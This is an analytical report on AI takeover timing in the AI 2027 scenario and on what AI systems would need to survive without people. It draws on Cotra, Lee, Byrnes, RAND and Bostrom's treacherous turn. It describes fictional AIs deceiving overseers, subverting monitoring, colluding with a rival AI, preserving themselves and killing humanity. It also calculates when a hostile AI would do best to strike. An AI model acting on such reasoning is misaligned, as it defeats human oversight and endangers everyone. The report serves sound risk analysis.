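# Robot self-sufficiency and the timing of AI takeover in AI 2027 and similar scenarios

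## How AI 2027 times its takeover

*AI 2027* is a month-by-month scenario of how artificial intelligence might overtake people at every kind of mental work, and what could follow. Five authors published it on 3 April 2025: Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher; Eli Lifland, a competitive forecaster; Thomas Larsen, who had worked in AI safety research and AI policy; Romeo Dean, then a student at Harvard; and Scott Alexander, a blogger who rewrote the drafts to make them more engaging. The AI Futures Project, a small research nonprofit, produced the scenario. Its announcement, *Our first project*, describes two branches, one ending in AI takeover and the other in "utopia (sort of)".

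AI 2027 follows two fictional companies, OpenBrain in America and its Chinese rival DeepCent, as each uses AI to build better AI faster. The story splits into two endings in October 2027, after OpenBrain's safety researchers find signs that the company's best model, Agent-4, is working against them. A joint committee of company and government officials votes on whether to keep using it, and the vote is six to four in both endings. In the slowdown ending, the committee decides to slow down and reassess, and OpenBrain goes back to models that people can monitor. In the race ending, the committee decides to keep using Agent-4, and humanity is dead by the middle of 2030.

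In the race ending of AI 2027, OpenBrain's AI is far smarter than any human by December 2027 and could plausibly attempt a coup. It does not kill humanity until two and a half years later, and it spends most of that time directing the construction of a robot economy. Whether the robots explain this delay matters if capable robots arrive later than AI 2027 assumes. A slower robot industry would postpone the killing if the AI first needs machines that can do human physical work, but it would do much less to keep people in charge if they lose control of the AI long before those machines exist.

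### What kind of forecast it is

AI 2027 presents its story as one of many possible futures and aims for predictive accuracy. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) wrote it by repeatedly asking what would happen next, scrapping whole drafts and starting again. They also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. Up to the end of 2026, the forecast relies on straight-line extrapolation of computing power, algorithms and test scores. After that, the AIs in the story begin to accelerate AI research, and the authors think the capability gains of 2027 could plausibly be up to about five times slower or faster than they depict. They compare forecasting from October 2027 onward to guessing the chess moves of a much stronger player. The robot build-up and the killing both come after that point, so the dates that matter most for this report are among the least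 certain in the document.

In a November 2025 note, the AI 2027 authors explain that 2027 was their modal year, the single likeliest one, for artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people across the board). Their median, the year by which they thought the chance reached one half, was somewhat later because the possible delays stretch much further than the possible early arrivals. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, a podcast interview by Daniel Filan released in August 2026 but recorded earlier, Lifland said that Kokotajlo's median was about 2027 when the writing began and 2028 by publication. Moving the whole plot back a year or two would have meant a lot of rewriting. Several newspapers later compared the old mode with a new median and reported a delay, an error that the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* tries to correct.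 The group has since revised its dates. In its 2026 follow-up, *AI 2040*, which is a recommendation and not a prediction, superintelligence would have come in 2030 had governments not delayed it.

Lifland also said that on the large questions (the timeline, whether the AI turns out hostile, how much governments get involved), the authors tried to write down what they thought most likely. They then added specifics that they knew were individually improbable. He gave the exact goals they assigned to the AI perhaps a 10 or 20 per cent chance. His answers about the length of the pause before the killing show that it is another of these specifics.

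### Misalignment, superintelligence and control

A misaligned AI is one whose goals differ from those its developers meant to give it. In AI 2027, the developers write their intentions into a document called the Spec and train each model to follow it, but they can check the result only by watching the model's behaviour. Agent-3, the model of early 2027, is misaligned because it learns to produce what looks good to its developers, but it does not plot. AI 2027 calls Agent-4 "adversarially misaligned", meaning that its copies collectively understand that their goals differ from the company's and are willing to scheme to achieve their own. Its goals are to do more AI research, gain knowledge and influence, and avoid shutdown, with almost no concern for what people want. Agent-4 then designs its successor, Agent-5, with the single goal of making the world safe for Agent-4.

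AI 2027 describes software in terms normally used for minds. It addresses this in a footnote: readers who doubt that an AI understands anything can substitute "behaves as if it understands", and the plot stays the same.

The scenario's table of milestones defines superintelligence as an AI much better than the best human at every cognitive task. OpenBrain reaches it in December 2027, nine months after its AI becomes a superhuman coder. In the interview, Lifland quantified "much better" as a gap between the AI and the best human that is twice the gap between the best human and the median human. Both versions of the definition cover only cognitive work, so an AI could meet either one without controlling any machine that can dig ore, lay a cable or repair a transformer. Agent-5 is roughly in that position for most of 2028.

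An AI has effective control once people can no longer overrule it or switch it off, whether or not they have noticed. Takeover happens when an AI gains that control against human wishes. It need not involve any deaths, and the people who have lost control may be living very comfortably. Extinction is the death of everyone. AI 2027 blurs takeover and extinction by titling its chapter about the killing "2030: Takeover". Filan did the same when he asked Lifland why an AI that is superintelligent in December 2027 "fully takes over" only in 2030. By these definitions, the takeover in the race ending is complete long before it kills anyone.

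### The race ending from December 2027 to mid-2030

At the end of 2027, senior politicians, cabinet officials and military leaders can consult Agent-5 directly, and almost everyone with access does so for hours a day. AI 2027 says Agent-5 could "plausibly launch an overt coup right now", but that this would be risky because people could probably still "pull the plug" if they tried. A footnote adds that humans still have greater physical capabilities, as well as nuclear weapons, and that Agent-5 prioritises reliability well above speed. Agent-5 therefore stays within the existing political order. It slants its advice and trades favours, and it breaks rules only where it is extremely sure it won't be caught. The chapter concludes that this was probably the last month in which humans had any plausible chance of controlling their own future.

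By mid-2028 Agent-5 has complete control of OpenBrain's computing hardware. It still needs permission for high-level decisions, but officials nearly always accept its recommendations, and it has completely subverted the system meant to monitor it. DeepCent's AI is also misaligned. The two systems have somewhat different goals but agree to support each other against the humans. Agent-5 then persuades the American military that China is using AI to build terrifying new weapons, and the Chinese AIs tell Chinese leaders the same about the United States.

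Both governments respond by creating special economic zones, where AI acts as central planner and ordinary regulation does not apply. Large numbers of workers who have lost their jobs to AI come to the zones for very high pay and build the first factories. Agent-5 directs every detail of their work through smartphones and augmented-reality glasses. Some of the new capacity makes consumer goods and some makes weapons, but most of it goes toward building more capacity. By the end of 2028, the zones are producing a million new robots a month.

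In an appendix, Kokotajlo and colleagues derive that pace from the Second World War, when car plants switched to making tanks and aircraft. They suppose that superintelligent management could make such a conversion about five times as fast. The converted factories make robots, which help build better factories, which make better robots. They estimate that the zone economy would double in about a year in isolation, and faster because it can trade with everyone else. For comparison, they use Tesla's Shanghai plant, which produces some 750,000 cars a year at about two tons each, or 1.5 million tons in total. Comparing floor areas with the Empire State Building, they guess that the plant weighs well under a million tons, so it produces more than its own weight in cars within a year. This is a loose guide, because cars are much simpler to make than car factories, and a car plant buys steel, chips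 and machine tools made by other firms. Kokotajlo and colleagues acknowledge that all of this is hard to predict.

In 2029 the two countries, by now bristling with new weapons, agree to end the build-up. Under international monitoring they replace both AIs with a jointly designed successor, Consensus-1, which is meant to serve both nations and everyone else. In truth the bargain is between the two misaligned AIs, and Consensus-1 carries forward their goals. It also has no rival left. (In the interview Lifland recalled the deal as happening in 2028; the published text puts it in 2029.)

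In AI 2027, late 2029 is a golden age for most people. Medicine can cure most diseases, poverty has ended, and a generous basic income supports those who have stopped working. Others still pretend to do their old jobs. The zones are overcrowded with robots and factories, so governments open more around the world. People know the machines would win any conflict, but they grow more trusting with each week that passes without treachery.

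By early 2030 the robot economy has filled the old zones, the new zones and large parts of the ocean, and the only room left is where people live. Consensus-1 has captured governments and media, so it gets permission to expand there without much difficulty. For about three months it builds around people, covering prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels. In mid-2030 it kills nearly everyone within hours with biological weapons, and drones hunt down the survivors. Industry continues without humans and spreads through the solar system.

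### Three dates that readers run together

In AI 2027, humans lose effective control at about the end of 2027. Lifland dated the "point of no return" to late 2027 or the end of that year, which agrees with the published chapter. The date is debatable, because people could probably still have switched the AI off that December. However, they had no realistic prospect of deciding to do so. Agent-5 had spent November learning what evidence would alarm the oversight committee and making sure that none appeared, and it had supplied plenty of reassuring evidence. By the middle of 2028, the monitoring had been subverted and the AI controlled the hardware, so people had largely lost the ability to switch it off. One could therefore date the loss of effective control to some months into 2028 without contradicting the plot.

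The AI systems and their machines are self-sufficient if they could survive and multiply after every human died. AI 2027 doesn't date when they reach this point in its narrative or footnotes, so readers have to infer it. The AI systems are not yet self-sufficient at the end of 2028, because AI 2027 gives the doubling time that the zones would have if they "were truly autonomous", which implies that they are not. According to a footnote, the young robot economy depends on shipments from the human one, and according to the appendix, it relies on human mines at first. The AI must be self-sufficient by mid-2030, because otherwise its takeover would cut off its own supplies.

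Late 2029 fits best within that year and a half. The robots no longer need people for anything important by then, and AI 2027's example of a surviving niche trade is collecting old equipment to sell as scrap. The appendix also supports this date. It predicts that once the robot economy has grown as large as the human economy, it will procure its own materials and energy, using mining machines and solar panels built in advance. Lifland lists robot factories, power plants and chip factories among the things the machines have built. Still, "obsolete" describes wages and usefulness, and nearly all human work can become worthless while a few jobs remain that only people can do. Late 2029 is a reasonable reading of the story, but a date a few months earlier or later would also fit.

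Extinction has the clearest date, mid-2030.

The pause has two unequal parts. For about two years, from the first real chance of a coup in December 2027 until late 2029, the AI depends on human workers and suppliers. For roughly six months or a little more after that, it could do without people but leaves them alive. Almost all of the prosperity comes during these two periods, after humans have lost control, and the people enjoying it take it as evidence that the AI is on their side.

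### What sets off the killing

AI 2027 has not always described the trigger in the same terms. In a short summary on the scenario's website, the AI releases the weapon that kills everyone once enough robots exist. Someone who read only that summary would conclude that extinction comes as soon as the AI has the robots it needs.

In the full narrative, however, Consensus-1 waits a long time by human standards because it wants to succeed reliably and its chances keep improving as it gains power. It acts in mid-2030 because it finds the remaining humans "too much of an impediment" to its expansion, not because it has reached a certain number of robots. If having enough robots were the trigger, the killing would have come in late 2029, and Consensus-1 would have had no reason to spend three months building around people it no longer needed.

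Lifland's spoken account is closer to the summary. He told AXRP that the AIs are "not in a rush" and want an extremely high probability of being able to survive on their own. Filan argued that AI progress in the story is so fast that a wait of years must depend on some slower process, perhaps building all the physical things the AI wants. Lifland agreed that this was the basic logic, with an intelligence explosion in 2027 and an industrial one in 2028 and 2029. But he also said that the authors did not feel strongly about the exact number of years and had not thought that much about the timing. He allowed that the AI might be in the odd position of being very confident that people will not take back control but unsure that its own industrial base is complete.

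That combination explains 2028 and most of 2029 well, but not so much the spring of 2030, when the machines have already filled large parts of the ocean. The narrative's explanation, that people are occupying land the AI wants, fits those last months better.

The killing in AI 2027 requires the robots, but they are not its immediate cause. Had Agent-5 killed everyone in the summer of 2028, it would have lost the people building its factories, the mines that supplied those factories, and before long the power stations that kept it running. AI 2027 never depicts Agent-5 weighing that option and rejecting it, so this is an inference from the economy it describes, though a fairly secure one.

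Consensus-1 has the robots for months and leaves people alone, so the robots are not enough by themselves to make it kill everyone. Lifland's estimate also supports this. He put the chance that a misaligned AI would kill all humans below 50 per cent, and said that many of the authors were close to 50 per cent when they wrote the scenario. He thought keeping people alive would slow the AI's industry only slightly, and that it could move them all to Antarctica if they were in the way. An AI with the same factories and a very slight regard for human beings might do that, but the survivors would have no more say over their future than the people who die in the published version.

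## What AI systems would need to survive without people

AI 2027 gives no date at which its machines stop needing people, and no test for deciding when they have. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, has since proposed a test in *Self-sufficient AI*, a post of 5 January. Cotra (2026) set aside the debate over whether existing systems already count as artificial general intelligence, and asked forecasters to predict the arrival of a completely self-sufficient AI population, a milestone that is harder to dispute.

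She defines such a population as AI systems plus the physical things that keep them running: their chips, the industry that makes and powers the chips, and robots able to build and maintain that industry. The population is self-sufficient if its AIs "could keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely" even if "every human being suddenly dropped dead". In a footnote, she defines "indefinitely" as until growth reaches hard physical limits, whatever they turn out to be. A data centre that ran on its own for twenty years and then shut down would fail this test, as would a fixed stock of machines that repaired itself forever but never grew.

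### Capability and deployment

Under this definition, self-sufficiency depends on where machines are deployed as well as on what the software can do. An AI might be able to run a power station through robots, but if the station's owners have relied on human engineers, there will be no robots there to take over when the engineers die. Cotra allows that the AI might find a creative way around this. Still, a model that could be self-sufficient in a heavily automated economy might not be in today's.

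She thinks this makes the milestone better for forecasting, because she expects AI companies, chip makers and their suppliers to automate their own work about as fast as the technology permits. She doubts that regulation, habit or physical bottlenecks would delay adoption inside the AI industry by more than a couple of years once the abilities exist. Someone who expects a ten-year lag disagrees with her about the future, and a definition based on "cognitive tasks" would hide that disagreement.

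By December 2027, Agent-5, the superintelligence in AI 2027, seems to have the abilities it would need to survive without people, but almost none of the machines. The next two years of the plot are mostly about deploying those machines.

There may be no clear date when AI systems become able to survive without people. Cotra expects a period in which robots do most of the work, people still do odd jobs, and it isn't clear how irreplaceable those people are, since nobody will remove them all to find out.

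### From the power supply down to the mine

Electricity would fail first. Practical Engineering (2022), an explainer series on infrastructure, reports that most telecommunications sites have batteries that last four to eight hours in a blackout, and that critical sites such as data centres often have generators with fuel for somewhat more than 24 to 48 hours. After that, somebody has to bring more fuel. Cooling also stops when the power does. Fortune's *AI's volatile power demand is damaging its own data centers* (2026) reported that rapid swings in AI's power demand were causing batteries, generators and cooling systems to malfunction or wear out far sooner than expected. An AI with no customers could reduce this damage by scheduling its work more smoothly, but it would still have to replace whatever broke.

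AI systems would also need to constantly repair the infrastructure they depend on. Cotra compares this to the way a living body keeps fighting decay, and imagines swarms of robots maintaining the power system and the buildings that house the chips. The robots would need repair too. In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, a debate for the magazine Asterisk, Cotra and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, disagreed about how hard that would be. Lee pointed out that a human body works for decades in all sorts of conditions. A robot that goes back to the factory every week because a motor in its elbow has worn down would be a poor substitute, even if its hands were excellent.

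AI systems would also need to replace their chips as they wear out. Most AI systems run on processors called GPUs, which last about five to seven years according to AI Impacts, a research group that studies the long-run effects of AI. Replacements come from one of the most complicated supply chains ever created, with only a few important firms at each step and the steps spread across several continents.

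Chip factories depend on mines. In Cotra's sketch, robots dig high-purity quartz from specialised mines, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers with lithography machines (which print circuit patterns using light), construct buildings to house the finished chips and build new power sources to run them. Asia Times lists a similar chain, from minerals through chips and data centres to robots, and describes control of the whole chain as control over AI's own reproduction.

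The last layer is invention. Good ores run out, industry heats and pollutes its surroundings, and a geomagnetic storm can wreck a power grid. To grow to many times its original size, the population would have to keep finding substitutes and eventually do science that no human has done. An AI could survive its first month without inventing anything, as long as it had something that could do the work of good electricians.

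For a while, the AIs could fit more copies of themselves on the same hardware by compressing themselves into smaller models or running more efficiently. Cotra expects those gains to run out.

Clara Collier, who moderated the Asterisk debate, found it very hard to separate the chips and energy that support AI from the rest of the economy, since every supplier has its own suppliers. One way to study these links is through input-output tables, the government statistics that record what each industry buys from every other. *The AI Industrial Explosion* uses these tables to compute how fast the economy's physical capital could reproduce itself if machines replaced all human labour. In the discussion of the version posted on the forum LessWrong, *AI industrial takeoff*, the author doubted that semiconductors would be the bottleneck, but had not investigated in detail and allowed that a problem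 could be hidden inside a larger sector. This gap matters because most people consider chip-making the hardest layer to rebuild. The tables show one industrial base that can reproduce itself, but it belongs to an economy that exists to feed, house and entertain people. A population of machines could probably manage with a smaller one, though nobody knows how much smaller.

### How many people, and how skilled

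Cotra considers full self-sufficiency a late milestone and suspects that weaker versions will matter more for policy. These versions differ in how many people the AIs still need and how much those people have to know.

In the loosest form of self-sufficiency, an AI makes all the decisions and a large unskilled workforce carries them out, wearing cameras and earpieces so that the AI can direct each movement. The special economic zones of AI 2027 work roughly like this in 2028. Lee thinks such a society would be possible a decade or longer before robots could do everything, provided people were willing to live in it. In a stricter form, machines do nearly all the physical work and a small number of people do the rest. Cotra's definition is stricter still and requires the machines to keep multiplying with no people left.

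A later post in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, grades sectors of the economy by what would happen to output if the people in them vanished. In farming today, output would fall by 100 per cent, because tractors and combine harvesters don't drive themselves to the fields. A sector reaches "adequacy" when the machines, left alone, can produce anything at all. It reaches "parity" when removing the AIs would hurt output more than removing the people. It reaches "supremacy" when output would rise if the people left. Chess has already reached supremacy, because a human paired with a good chess program can at best agree with every move the program makes.

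"AI production supremacy" applies the top grade to everything involved in making and running AI, from power plants to chip factories. Human help would add nothing, and dealing with people would be more trouble than their work was worth. Cotra places this well past bare self-sufficiency. She thinks a civilisation at this level would outdo humans at almost any physical task whose result an outsider could check, and that every country would by then depend on a fully automated military.

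Some simple algebra, which is not in Cotra's posts but follows from them, relates these grades to the definition. Let *b* be the share of their own stock that unaided machines can build in a year, and *d* the share that wears out. Adequacy requires only that *b* is above zero, while self-sufficiency requires that *b* stays above *d*. If chips last six years on average, *d* for chips is about one sixth, so the machines would have to replace about 17 per cent of their chips every year to keep the number constant. A robot industry could therefore reach adequacy while its stock was still shrinking.

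By these grades, the AI in AI 2027 could have killed humanity earlier and still survived. By mid-2030, people are only an obstacle to it, which puts it much closer to supremacy than to bare self-sufficiency.

Cotra and Lee disagreed most sharply about the middle grade. Both accept Cotra's guess that tens of millions of people probably sustain today's AI systems, though nobody has counted. She thinks the number could plausibly fall to thousands after heavy automation, assuming there are millions of robots and people do only the remaining fiddly work, as in almost fully automated factories where someone picks things up and puts them down. Lee didn't believe this. He first put the number at tens of millions, then said he didn't know whether it was millions, tens of millions or hundreds of millions, but that it was certainly more than thousands.

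His reason is that the tasks left over for people are spread across many places, so a single workforce in one location couldn't do them. A robot may do 99 per cent of a job in a Chilean mine, but someone has to be at the mine for the other 1 per cent, and other people have to climb telephone poles and join fibre-optic cables in crawl spaces.

Rough arithmetic partly supports Lee. If 30 million people are necessary now, automating 99 per cent of every job would leave work for the equivalent of 300,000 full-time workers. The real number would be higher, because the work is scattered across many sites and each worker would be idle most of the day. Getting down to 3,000 would require automating 99.99 per cent. Lee's example of self-driving cars suggests that nobody could predict how long this last step would take. Ten years ago the software of Waymo, a driverless-taxi company, handled 99 per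 cent of cases correctly, and it proved very hard to predict when it would reach 99.99 per cent. But the calculation assumes that a machine economy would make every product the present one makes. If it dropped most of them, it could close the mine in Chile and would no longer need a person there. Cotra wants a detailed map of who does what in AI production, updated every year. Until one exists, both Cotra and Lee are relying mostly on intuition.

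Their forecasts are correspondingly far apart. She thinks full self-sufficiency is more likely than not within ten years, while his median estimate is fifty years.

### Tacit knowledge and untested skills

In 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, compared losing a conflict with a powerful AI to everybody on Earth falling over dead within the same second. AI Impacts replied in an essay that if this happened in a world like the present one, the AI would be doomed too, because the people who run the grid, make the spare parts and build the chips would be dead. It concluded that "murdering all humans is suicide" for the AI unless the AI has first made sure that it can do their work.

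RAND, the American policy research institute, identified a similar requirement in its 2025 report *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, which examined whether an AI could wipe out humanity through nuclear war, disease or deliberate heating of the climate. Michael Vermeer, who proposed the study, explained in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that the AI would need four things: the aim of causing extinction, control over the physical systems involved, the ability to persuade people and conceal what it was doing, and the ability to keep running without human support. If it lacked any of these, the attempt would fail. It would need the last because some people would survive any first attack, and the AI would have to keep running to go after them. The infrastructure that AI now depends on "would almost certainly shut down" once enough people had died, according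 to the report as quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025).

RAND's requirement is easier to meet than Cotra's, because an AI with large reserves might keep running through the aftermath, perhaps for years, without being able to make a new chip. RAND's requirement also applies only to extinction. The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch organisation, objected in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* that an AI would first take control, which would require killing far fewer people and perhaps none, and could then take as long as it needed to cause extinction.

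The AI Impacts essay's more original argument is that much of the knowledge needed to run a chip factory is tacit, meaning that it exists only in the heads of engineers who learned it through apprenticeship and experience. Other organisations have found this knowledge difficult to copy. An AI might well be able to work it all out, but if it gave up human help before trying, its survival would depend on skills it had never tested. Robots with perfect hands wouldn't solve this problem, because most people have good hands and could not do a chip technician's job.

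Lee made the point with a thought experiment in which every employee of the semiconductor industry disappears, leaving behind the machines and the textbooks. He thought it would quite possibly take the rest of humanity decades to restart the factories, because thousands of people in Taiwan each know details such as which settings keep a certain machine from producing a certain fault. Cotra replied that firms will already have trained AI on this knowledge, because replacing scarce experts is profitable. She added that by then AIs may learn well enough to read the textbooks, do the job badly at first, and improve by trial and error.

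Cotra's first answer only works if the experts are still working while the machines learn from them, so it gives a hostile AI a reason to leave them in their jobs. The second can work after the experts are dead, but only if the AI has enough time and spare equipment to allow for mistakes. The second answer also has to cover obscure suppliers far upstream, and Collier remarked that there may be less money in training an AI to do each job there. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to do those jobs.

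AI Impacts grants that an AI could rehearse surviving without people, but thinks people would notice. Finding out whether an AI is making semiconductors or running its own power grid seems much easier than finding out whether it is lying about its goals. This is a good argument against a secret rehearsal, but a weaker one when companies and governments pay the AI to do the work. They do so in AI 2027, where the whole robot economy serves as a rehearsal, in the open and with people's approval.

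A critical commenter on the essay complained that it never considers the problem from the AI's side, and so misses obvious ways to reduce the difficulties. For example, the AI only needs good reason to believe, when it acts, that it can get a chip factory running before its existing chips fail. With everyone dead, most of the demand for electricity would disappear, and the machines could use fuel, metals and spare parts meant for people. The AI would then be weighing the risk that people stop it or build a rival against the risk that it can't get a factory running in time.

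On this view, an AI becomes able to survive killing everyone some time before the robot economy is complete. Cotra's wording arguably allows for this, since she asks whether the AIs *could* keep multiplying if everyone died and does not require every mine and factory to run without people already. In AI 2027 the young robot economy still relies on human mines, but an AI with that many robots might be reasonably confident that it could take over the mines in time. Based on the plot, late 2029 is a reasonable guess for when its machines stop needing people, but the AI may have been able to survive without them earlier.

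How much earlier depends on how little an AI could start from.

### The smallest viable start

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, has argued online that an AI could need very little to survive without people. In his scenario, every human has died, and an AI about as capable as the mathematician John von Neumann is running on one chip, with a solar panel for power and two robots that it controls remotely. The robots collect more chips and panels, and each pair supports another copy of the AI. They also build more robots from salvaged parts, crude ones at first. Byrnes notes that students have built fingerless robots for about $20,000 that can vacuum a floor or cook a meal under remote control. The AI has no deadline, solar panels last about thirty years, and there are usable processors in ordinary houses and hundreds of millions more in data centres.

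His critic replied that all this equipment depends on modern industry and would stop working within weeks or months without it. The grid would collapse in days, leaving no power for rebuilding. Byrnes answered that he had included solar panels so that the AI wouldn't need the grid. He conceded that home solar systems are often wired to shut down when the grid does, but thought a resourceful engineer could get around this with car batteries and scavenged parts. The critic had missed that the AI was off the grid, and accepted that in this case it could rebuild supply chains, though slowly and painfully. Earlier, the critic had guessed that an AI that hadn't first automated the economy would need at least 300 to 3,000 years before it could keep producing robots, because it would have little computing power and the easily reached resources would be gone.

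So they agreed more than it first appeared. They accepted that the grid would not be enough to keep a handful of machines running, and that losing it would not necessarily shut the machines down. They still disagreed widely about speed, and much of that disagreement depends on three further questions.

Byrnes believes that human-level intelligence will eventually run on very modest hardware. If controlling each robot instead takes thousands of linked processors, an AI could not rely on hardware scavenged from houses and would need large data centres, with their power and cooling.

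If each generation of robots built from scrap is a little less precise than the one that built it, and the original robots wear out, production will eventually fail. Byrnes instead expects the robots to improve through trial and error, with working robots repairing broken ones.

The last question is how simple a chip factory can be. Byrnes argues that the present supply chain is complicated because firms designed it to make chips cheaply, not to be simple. Electron-beam lithography, which draws a circuit with a beam of electrons, can produce finer detail than the light-based machines that print today's best chips, and he says the equipment is vastly easier to build. It is also extremely slow. No company would fill square kilometres of warehouse with such machines, but an AI with no competitors and plenty of time might. This is plausible but untried, and it covers only one stage of chip-making,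 so the AI would still need a source of wafers, chemicals and clean rooms.

### How long the stocks would last

A partly equipped AI survives only if its stocks last longer than the rebuilding takes. The calculation below is based on little evidence. Its figure of five to seven years for GPUs is a service life, not a measured failure rate, and it includes no estimate of how long robots would last in these conditions.

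An AI that killed everyone today would run out of power long before it could rebuild the infrastructure it needs. A data centre with typical reserves has hours of battery power and a few days of generator fuel. Some people expect hydroelectric and nuclear stations to run unattended for weeks or months, so three months of power is a generous assumption. Rebuilding takes years even with people alive to do the work. 404 Media's *Data Centers Are Easy to Build* reported that a new data centre takes about a year to build and that the energy infrastructure to power it can take a decade.

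Now suppose that the AI has solar panels off the grid, a fleet of robots and a large stock of chips. Four assumptions make the sum manageable:

- The panels last thirty years, as Byrnes supposes, or the AI can replace them, so power is not the limit.
- The robots repair or replace one another as fast as they break.
- Rebuilding requires a fixed number of working chips, *M*, out of a starting stock of *N*.
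- Chips fail at a constant rate, with an average life of *L* years.

If chips age whether or not they are switched on, the number left after *t* years is *N* × e^(−*t*/*L*), and the stock falls to *M* after *L* × ln(*N*/*M*) years. If chips in storage don't age, the AI can run *M* at a time and store the rest, and the stock lasts *L* × *N*/*M* years. The table uses two values for *L*. Six years is the middle of the AI Impacts range, and twenty years is an assumed value to represent Byrnes's view that well-kept processors last for decades.

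| Starting stock, as a multiple of the chips needed | Six-year life, spares age | Twenty-year life, spares age | Six-year life, stored spares don't age |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 4 years | 14 years | 12 years |
| 10 times | 14 years | 46 years | 60 years |
| 100 times | 28 years | 92 years | 600 years |

This comparison assumes that restarting chip production would take twenty to thirty years, based on Lee's "decades." Lee was talking about humans with the rest of the economy intact, and an AI might learn faster but have far fewer workers. A stock ten times the minimum runs out too soon if chips last six years and spares age, but lasts long enough in the other two columns. A stock a hundred times the minimum is about enough even in the worst case. If the critic's estimate of 300 to 3,000 years is more accurate, almost nothing in the table is enough. The 600-year entry might reach the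 lower end of that range, but it isn't credible because the panels, the robots and the solder on the circuit boards would have failed centuries earlier.

Stockpiling spares has diminishing returns when the spares age. Each tenfold increase in the stockpile adds the same number of years of operation, about 14 for short-lived chips. Halving the time it takes to build a crude chip factory would often help more than enlarging the stockpile.

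The assumption about the robots is the one most likely to make the calculation wrong. A fleet whose robots last three years on average can hold its numbers if each robot restores one other every three years. If they last a week, as in Lee's example of the worn elbow, each has to restore one every week on top of its other work. Lee remarked that breakdowns like that wouldn't matter much if an AI needed only a thousand robot bodies, because it could keep repairing or replacing them. That is true while a factory is making motors for them, but much less clear if the thousand robots have to rely on scrap.

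Agent-5 is in a better position at the end of 2028 than any of these. It has factories, a million new robots a month and a superintelligence's grasp of engineering, and mines are among the easier things on the list to take over. It might be able to rebuild in months. Today's systems would not survive killing everyone, even if every number in the example were doubled or halved. The cases in between depend on things that nobody has measured.

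### Manufacturing without humanoid robots

Humanoid robots are only one way of doing physical work. Cotra imagines that AIs might eventually run inside microscopic machines, similar to bacteria, that copy themselves within hours from abundant elements such as carbon and oxygen. In her January post, this happens late, after a long period of industrial growth. But in the debate with Lee, she suggested that a superintelligent AI in a data centre might direct people and robots in laboratory research and develop small, self-replicating, partly biological machines before anyone had built enough robots to run the conventional economy.

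Such machines would avoid several of the difficulties above, because they would need no quartz mine or lithography and would replace themselves as they wore out. Byrnes suggests something related for computing. Since brains exist, he argues, it must be possible for robots to grow something brain-like in vats, using little more than plants and oxygen.

All of this is highly speculative. Bacteria copy themselves and brains think, which shows that physics permits such things, but not that anyone can design a version that runs an AI's software, or how long that would take. Nobody has grown a computer capable of running a modern AI system. Lee would not rule the idea out, but thought it might need a different technological paradigm that took decades to develop. He observed that aeroplanes outdo birds in some respects, yet engineers still have no idea how to build a bird. Cotra thinks it hard to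 justify giving the idea a very low probability, mainly because she expects minds far beyond the human level to discover radically new technology faster than Lee expects.

Byrnes's critic granted, for the sake of argument, that some technology could eliminate most of the supply chain, but argued that developing it would still take a year or more of real-world experiments. Those experiments need laboratories, electricity and reagents, all of which people would supply at first. An AI taking this route would still depend on people for a time, though probably a shorter one, and could become self-sufficient with very few robots. Counting humanoid robots would therefore not show how close it was to managing without people.

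## Why a misaligned AI would wait, and why it might not

An AI that still needs people has an obvious reason not to kill them, but its reason for leaving them in charge, or apparently in charge, is less obvious. The race ending depends on both reasons.

The idea that a hostile AI would behave well until it could win is older than AI 2027. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named it the "treacherous turn" in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He argued that a weak AI has reason to cooperate whatever its goals, because people would switch off or retrain a system that fought them. Once a hostile AI is strong enough to win, it stops cooperating without warning. A long record of good behaviour is therefore weak evidence that an AI is friendly, since a hostile AI that understood its position would behave the same way.

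Agent-5 and its successor, Consensus-1, follow this pattern closely. But "strong enough" can mean able to beat people or able to live without them, and in the race ending those are about two years apart. The argument for waiting through those two years has five premises:

1. Killing people before the AI is self-sufficient would destroy the AI too.
2. The AI's goals reach far enough ahead that a delay of some years costs it little.
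3. Its position improves with time.
4. People will build the robots for it.
5. The risk that someone exposes or replaces it stays low while it waits.

Only the first premise is specifically about killing. The others bear on any open move, including a coup that left everyone alive.

### Dying with its victims

*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) presents a game-theoretic model of an AI that depends on people. In the model, θ is the fraction of its output that the AI could still produce if people stopped supplying labour and infrastructure. An AI with θ = 1 would lose nothing without them, while an AI with θ = 0 would produce nothing and so would gain nothing by killing everyone.

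The middle of the range is harder to judge. An AI at θ = 0.3 would lose most of its output but might rebuild from what remained, or its machines might wear out first. Mohseni's number applies to a single moment, so we can't tell from it which would happen. The premise is therefore very secure for today's systems but gets weaker well before the robot economy is complete.

The premise also assumes that the AI needs to survive. In AI 2027, individual copies of Agent-4 don't mind being shut down, because that happens constantly in ordinary research. The collective does try to preserve itself, since survival helps with everything else it wants. Survival would help with most goals, but an AI that wanted only to cause one particular event might accept its own destruction to achieve it.

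An AI that would destroy itself by killing the workers it depends on has a reason to keep them alive, but it could still take control and keep them working. An early takeover could therefore make sense.

### How far ahead the goals reach

Some people argue that a superintelligence would hurry, because a few galaxies pass permanently out of its reach every year. Lifland said on AXRP that he and his co-authors don't find this persuasive, because those galaxies are a small fraction of what the AI could eventually have.

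A rough calculation shows how patient the AI has to be to follow the plot. Suppose its chance of success is 30 per cent if it moves now and 95 per cent if it waits two and a half years. Waiting is better unless a successful takeover loses more than about 37 per cent of its value to the AI with each year of delay. Almost any AI that plans more than a month ahead would wait. If its chance is already 90 per cent, however, waiting for 95 per cent is better only if the yearly loss is less than about 2 per cent. An AI that cares about eventually using other galaxies would easily be patient enough to wait, but an AI only as impatient as an ordinary investor would not.

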